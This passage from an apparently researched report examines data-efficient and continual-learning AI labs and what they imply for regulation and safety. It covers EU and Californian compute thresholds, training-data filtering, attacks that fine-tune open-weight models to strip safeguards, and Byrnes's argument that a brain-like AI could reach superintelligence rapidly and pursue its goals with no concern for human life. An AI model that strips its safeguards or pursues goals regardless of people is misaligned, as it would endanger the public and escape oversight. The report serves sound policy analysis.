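In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method that uses a model as its own teacher. One copy of the model gets a worked example in its prompt. A second copy answers the same question without the example, and training moves its predictions toward those of the first. Because the second copy trains on its own answers instead of someone else's, its parameters tend to change less. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored 70.2% on a set of science questions, compared with 66.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model lost much less of its earlier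 ability. After training on events that took place after its original training, the model correctly answered 98% of questions that used the new facts indirectly, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it also did worse than fine-tuning, because the model was too poor at learning from its prompt to teach itself. So the method depends on an ability that today's models get from pretraining on trillions of tokens, and it wouldn't help a lab train its first capable model from little data.

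Tworek stresses a different obstacle, which is that training is fragile. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, engineers went back to roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. They could do this because they had saved copies of the model and were watching only one run. A laboratory with a million customers, each with a model that learns all day, would need training that almost never goes wrong.

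### Learning on the job and learning more from a fixed dataset

In the earlier data-efficiency experiments, such as NanoGPT Slowrun, the learner gets all its text at the start and can read it in any order, any number of times, before training ends. A continual learner gets its data in the order that events happen and can't look ahead. It also has to forget selectively. A sales assistant should remember how to calculate a discount but forget last year's price list, and a replay system that keeps training it on old documents may reinforce the old prices.

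A system can have either continual learning or data efficiency without the other. An online store's recommendation model may update every day from millions of clicks, so it learns continually but needs an enormous amount of data. The Tiny Recursive Model learns Sudoku from a thousand puzzles but doesn't keep learning after training.

Some methods for using less data would make forgetting worse. Strong weight decay, for example, keeps shrinking any parameter that the new data doesn't use. At a learning rate of 0.001, such a parameter would lose half its value in about 6,900 steps with the usual weight decay of 0.1, but in only about 220 steps with Kim and colleagues' 3.2. That does no harm when a model trains repeatedly on the same text, but a model that moved on to new work would soon forget the old work.

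Still, a continual learner in a single workplace would badly need data efficiency. Someone who reads for eight hours every working day takes in about 40 million tokens a year, less than a third of what a 13-year-old has encountered by BabyLM's estimate. A developer could pool the experience of 1,000 offices to get 40 billion tokens, but many firms would refuse to share theirs. Useful feedback is scarcer than text. Tworek gives the example of starting a company, where the founders may wait five to ten years to learn whether an early decision was good.

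In return, continual learning could reduce how much a model has to learn in advance. Developers now train a model on tax law, dozens of programming languages and medieval history because they don't know what its users will ask. If the model could learn a subject when it first needed to, developers could leave some of that text out of pretraining. The reduction would be largest for a model that does one job for a long time. A general assistant that answers a million people's questions on the same day would still need most of the knowledge from the start.

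In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory, and Dan Biderman describe their neolab, Engram, a business built on continual learning for individual customers. They imagine everyone having a model that is always training, and Lin wants it to learn a company's private data as well as today's models have learned the capital of France. Engram's aim is close to Core Automation's, but Engram can start with an existing model and teach it one customer's documents, so it doesn't need to replace pretraining first.

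### The two companies compared

| | Core Automation | Flapping Airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Models stop learning after training and need too much data | Models need far more data than people do, and chips are scarce |
| Target | 100 times less data (press report) | 1,000 times less data in one talk; human gap put at 100,000 times or more |
| Method disclosed | None in detail; new algorithms and designs, with agents automating research | None in detail; new loss functions, perhaps no gradient descent |
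| Founders' experience | Tworek worked on GPT-4 and led OpenAI's reasoning models | Stanford research on GPU software and statistics, a start-up incubator, Neuralink |
| Money | $100 million raised; up to $500 million more sought in August | $1.18 billion raised |
| Intended market | Its own research first, then office work and industry | First firms short of data, later firms that want cheaper AI |
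| Evidence shown | None | A demonstration of GPU software, but no gain in data efficiency |

Core Automation's reported target of a 100-fold gain is more modest and easier to connect to existing results. The best ensemble in NanoGPT Slowrun was about 13 times as data-efficient as ordinary training, so reaching 100 times would take roughly three more doublings. If that gain held at large scale, DeepSeek would need 330 billion training tokens instead of 33 trillion, which is still about 2,500 times what a 13-year-old has encountered. The gain would still be valuable, because the 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali text would be as useful for training as 418 billion are now, and that is more than all the English text used to train Arkios.

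The companies also disagree about how to look for a breakthrough. Flapping Airplanes' founders think radical ideas are cheap to test because the bad ones fail in small models. Tworek suspects that nobody has solved continual learning because it takes research at scale, and the few laboratories that can afford it have been working on other things. If he is right, Core Automation needs money more urgently than Flapping Airplanes does, yet it has raised about a twelfth as much. Its advantage is that Tworek has already turned a research idea into models that millions of people use, and knows what tends to go wrong in the process.

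He also acknowledges that the bet could fail commercially. In the interview that Stellar Moments summarizes, he described one possible future in which targeted data drives progress and laboratories specialize, and another in which a single research breakthrough improves a model at everything. He said he didn't know which was coming. Core Automation and Flapping Airplanes would both do much better in the second, unless a larger laboratory made the breakthrough first.

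### What other new laboratories think is missing

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to Stanciuc. LeCun thinks AI lacks a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change and what an action would do to it. The model learns mainly from video and predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel.

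This is partly a bet on data efficiency. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained the model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. The approach greatly reduced the need for expensive robot data by using cheap video, though a million hours of video is about 62 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

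Ineffable Intelligence, in London, is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience, to reach superintelligence. Its founder, David Silver, led much of Google DeepMind's work on the method. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Sequoia, one of Flapping Airplanes' first investors, led the round with Lightspeed Ventures.

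Learning from experience avoids the shortage of human-written text, but it doesn't require a model to learn from less data. In the first version of AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* program that Silver and three of his new colleagues built at DeepMind, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of the game in two weeks. This approach works when a computer can simulate the task quickly. It wouldn't help a biologist who waits a week for each result, unless Ineffable also finds a more efficient way to learn. The company may be looking for one, since Kahn notes that its new head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

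Flourish, Thomas Reardon's start-up, also takes the brain as its model, but its goal is to save energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by age 13 it has used roughly 2,300 kilowatt-hours. Repeating Chinchilla's training on H100 chips at 700 watts each would use about 290,000 kilowatt-hours, or 126 times as much. Chinchilla was trained on about 10,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, so the gap in data is far larger than the gap in energy. A chip that used a hundredth of the power would nearly close the energy gap, but the model would still need all 1.4 trillion tokens of training data.

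## What would data-efficient AI change for safety and regulation?

As of early December 2026, Flapping Airplanes does not appear to have published a safety policy, any safety research or a plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. It has no model on sale, so it needs these less than OpenAI does, but other people have had to work out what its success would mean for safety and regulation.

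*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) directly examines this question for machine learning in general. Other relevant work covers cheaper training, filtered training data or AI modeled on the brain. We can only infer how that work applies to a data-efficient learner, because nobody has yet built one to test.

### Laws that count operations

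Several laws use how much computation a model's training took to decide which models need the most oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of roughly 10^23 operations for counting a text-generating model as general-purpose. Developers of models above that threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

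These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company without revenue could therefore still face a large fine. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025).

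California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Data efficiency alone doesn't bring a model under any of these thresholds, because the 6 × N × D rule counts every pass through the text. Take a model with a trillion parameters that trains 100 times on 100 million tokens, somewhat less text than a 13-year-old has encountered. It needs

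6 × 10^12 × 10^8 × 100 = 6 × 10^22 operations

which is less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the model instead has 10^14 parameters, about as many as the brain has connections, and trains 1,000 times on the same text, the total is 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The table uses the chip prices assumed earlier for Chinchilla.

| Training run | Operations | Cost | Thresholds passed |
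|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT Slowrun's April record | 3 × 10^21 | $5,400 | None |
| Trillion parameters, 100 passes | 6 × 10^22 | $100,000 | None |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | $1 million | EU general-purpose |
| 100 trillion parameters, 1,000 passes | 6 × 10^25 | $100 million | EU systemic risk |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 10^27 | $1.7 billion | EU systemic risk, California |

More generally, if a new method matches GPT-6 Astra with 1/k as much text, but uses a model with m times as many parameters and makes e passes over the text instead of one, training takes m × e / k times as many operations. With a thousandfold gain in data efficiency, a model of the same size could make up to ten passes without exceeding 10^25 operations. Smith suspects the model would also have to be larger. If it were five times larger, ten passes would take 5 × 10^25 operations.

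But a machine that learned with as little computation as a person would probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 4 × 10^23 operations by age 13, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. The total would exceed the threshold only near the top of his range, at 10^17 operations a second.

Lawmakers foresaw part of this problem. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, and it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based partly on its benchmark results and number of users. Another criterion is the size of the training dataset, which would make a data-efficient model look weaker than it is. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

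These remedies work only if officials know that the model exists. A developer has to notify the Commission when a model meets the 10^25 threshold, but not below it. The Act also exempts research on models that have not reached the market, which probably covers what Flapping Airplanes does today. Relying heavily on this exemption is risky, though. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly.

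### Who gains when models need less data?

Tucker and colleagues describe two effects of data efficiency. Developers with little data can reach a level of performance they couldn't before (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance from the data they already have (the performance effect). The access effect suggests that small firms will catch up with large ones, but the performance effect helps large firms too.

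The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much the gap might narrow. Suppose one firm has 33 trillion tokens, another has a hundredth as many, and they train models of the same size. The firm with less data would have a loss 0.177 higher. If a new method made each token as useful as a thousand are now, the data term in each firm's loss would fall by a factor of 1,000^0.28, or about 6.9, and the gap would shrink to 0.026.

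A small gap in performance can still be worth a lot of money. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system that is right 99% of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first mistake, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 999. A large company also earns more from the same improvement because it has more customers. In a market where the best product gets nearly all the sales, the leading company still has the best product after a new method improves everyone's models.

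Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same reasoning to the cost of computing. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, a capability spreads from the largest developers to mid-sized companies and eventually individuals. But the largest developers can use the same improvements to build something better, so they tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

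Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that overseeing the developers with the most computing power can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time. Governments could prepare defenses before a dangerous capability spreads. How well this works depends on the danger. A company can use an AI that finds software flaws to fix those flaws before attackers exploit them, but a model that predicts proteins well may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

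A sudden breakthrough would shorten that period. If algorithms cut training costs threefold a year and chips cut them another 1.5-fold, a run that costs $1.7 billion today will cost $1 million in about five years. A thousandfold gain in compute efficiency would immediately cut the cost to $1.7 million.

The argument for watching the largest developers also assumes that they get new methods as early as anyone else. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption, but mainly to allow for large companies that keep their own discoveries secret. If Flapping Airplanes, a company of a few dozen people, found a much better method and kept it secret, a new capability might appear there first, and regulators watching the largest developers could miss it.

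So far, though, researchers have gained data efficiency mainly by using more computation, as in NanoGPT Slowrun. If a breakthrough also required more computation, owning data would matter less and owning chips more. Publishers and data suppliers would lose bargaining power to the AI companies, and the companies with the largest clusters could get further ahead. Power would spread more widely only if the new method also took little computation to run, or if its inventors published it and many fields turned out to need only small models.

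### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can leave text on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, out of the training data. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Attackers usually need at most a few hundred steps of such training to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how robust training-data filtering is. They searched every document for terms common in sensitive biology papers. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest. The other version used a small classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to keep during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

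O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they also used versions that make guessing harder. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not make them noticeably worse at other subjects.

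The team attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Even ordinary training on Wikipedia text broke those other safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

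O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could easily run 10,000 steps, since the whole attack took 17 hours on two chips. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The test they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

A learner that needs fewer examples would weaken this obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues did not test one, but if a new method were a thousand times as data-efficient on this material, an attacker could get the effect of 305 million tokens from 305,000, or about two books.

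Mistakes in filtering would matter more too. If a filter catches 99% of the dangerous text, an ordinary model still learns from the remaining 1%. A model that learns a thousand times as much from each token would learn ten times as much from that 1% as the ordinary model would from all the dangerous text. The filter would have to catch 99.999% to give the same protection it gives with the ordinary model. A better learner might also use ordinary textbooks to work out some of the missing knowledge.

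This threat depends on attackers having the new method and applying it to the model they downloaded, which they may be unable to do if the method works only with a special model design. But filtered models are already vulnerable to information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a second safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both extra training and a supplied passage.

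That weakness can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model and let only trusted researchers connect it to a database containing that knowledge. A model that learns quickly from what it reads would suit this arrangement well, as long as it didn't retain the material for its next user.

### Datasets small enough to read

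Filtering would also be easier if a model needed only 100 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and a team of 30 could do it in a month. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would take one person about 825,000 working years. With a collection as small as 100 million tokens, a developer could check the source of every document, get permission from the authors and remove private information by hand.

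Outsiders could also check more. To find out what a model learned from one source, a researcher can retrain it without that source and compare the results. Training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, or roughly $40,000 of chip time. If data-efficient training also needed less computing, many university groups could afford such experiments and train their own models from scratch. Hospitals and speakers of small languages could train their own too, using collections that are now too small to be useful.

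Tucker and colleagues see another benefit for human oversight. Some safety methods train a model on people's judgments of its behavior, which are an especially expensive kind of data. If the model could learn from 100 careful judgments instead of 100,000 quick ones, a developer could get them from experts rather than from whoever was available.

But a small dataset leaves out rare cases. Suppose a dangerous reaction to a drug appears once in every 100,000 patient records. Ten million records would contain about 100 examples, but 10,000 records would have less than a 10% chance of containing any. A model trained on the smaller collection could do very well in testing and still fail on a patient who has that reaction. Tucker and colleagues recommend deliberately adding unusual cases to the tests. They also worry that easier training will tempt more people to deploy fragile systems.

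The effect on privacy depends partly on whether companies would want more data or less. Tucker and colleagues argue that if a better method multiplies the value of every data point, collecting more becomes more worthwhile. On the Chinchilla curve, though, making each token count as a thousand would divide the loss reduction from an additional token by 6.9. Companies might therefore collect less, but they could learn more about people from the data they already hold. A shop, for example, might need fewer purchases to guess that a customer is pregnant.

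### Could a small laboratory cause a sudden jump?

The most alarming argument about brain-like learning comes from Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain's methods might carry over to AI. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field, and that a different kind of AI eventually will. His reasoning has several steps:

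1. The human cortex runs more or less one learning method throughout. It is simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People have used it to invent farming and rockets, so there must be a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found.
2. An AI built on this method would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a developer could train one to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that the largest models used in 2022.
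3. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself, so getting it to do anything impressive would be most of the work. Going from there to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.
4. The change could therefore take less than two years, possibly less than a week, and happen before anyone had put an earlier version to use.

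If Byrnes is right, existing laws would not cover the kind of AI he describes. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, too little even for the EU to count the model as general-purpose. At the chip prices assumed earlier, training would cost about $35,000. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organizations could then train such a system, so knowing the location of every large data center would help only slightly. Testing would also be difficult, because a model that keeps learning might fail a test of a dangerous skill and acquire the skill a week later. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that without a conceptual breakthrough in safety, this kind of AI would pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

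Byrnes wrote before Flapping Airplanes existed, but the company resembles the laboratories that worry him. It is looking for a different learning method, takes the brain as proof that one exists, and has enough staff to do 30 person-years of work in little more than a year. He argues that people who invent such a method add to the danger, even when they believe their work will make AI safer. The resemblance is weaker on computing power, because a method that used a thousandth of the data but just as much computing would not let superintelligence run on a gaming graphics card.

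A commenter on the first essay disputes the speed of the change. He or she expects any new method to be weak and inefficient at first, and thinks developers would combine it with language models instead of starting from scratch. Even a simple idea can take a long time to get right. Someone could explain most of how a modern language model works in about 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to develop one.

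The commenter also questions how quickly a learner would pass through the human range. Programs for chess and Go took many years to advance from amateur level to beating the champions. Even AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, would probably have needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player's.

Events since 2025 have weakened another part of Byrnes's case. He described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for language models and said it was unclear how to improve them beyond it. He also gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple, undiscovered solution, and AI has since helped to prove it. The proof supports his point that valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but it also suggests that systems built on language models can find some of them. That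 makes it more likely that a large laboratory's models will discover a better learning method, or become superintelligent without one.

The disagreement matters for regulation because it is about where the first dangerous system would appear. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research. That run could well exceed 10^25 operations, an amount of computing that would cost as little as $17 million. Flapping Airplanes could afford that, and if it offered the resulting model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission.
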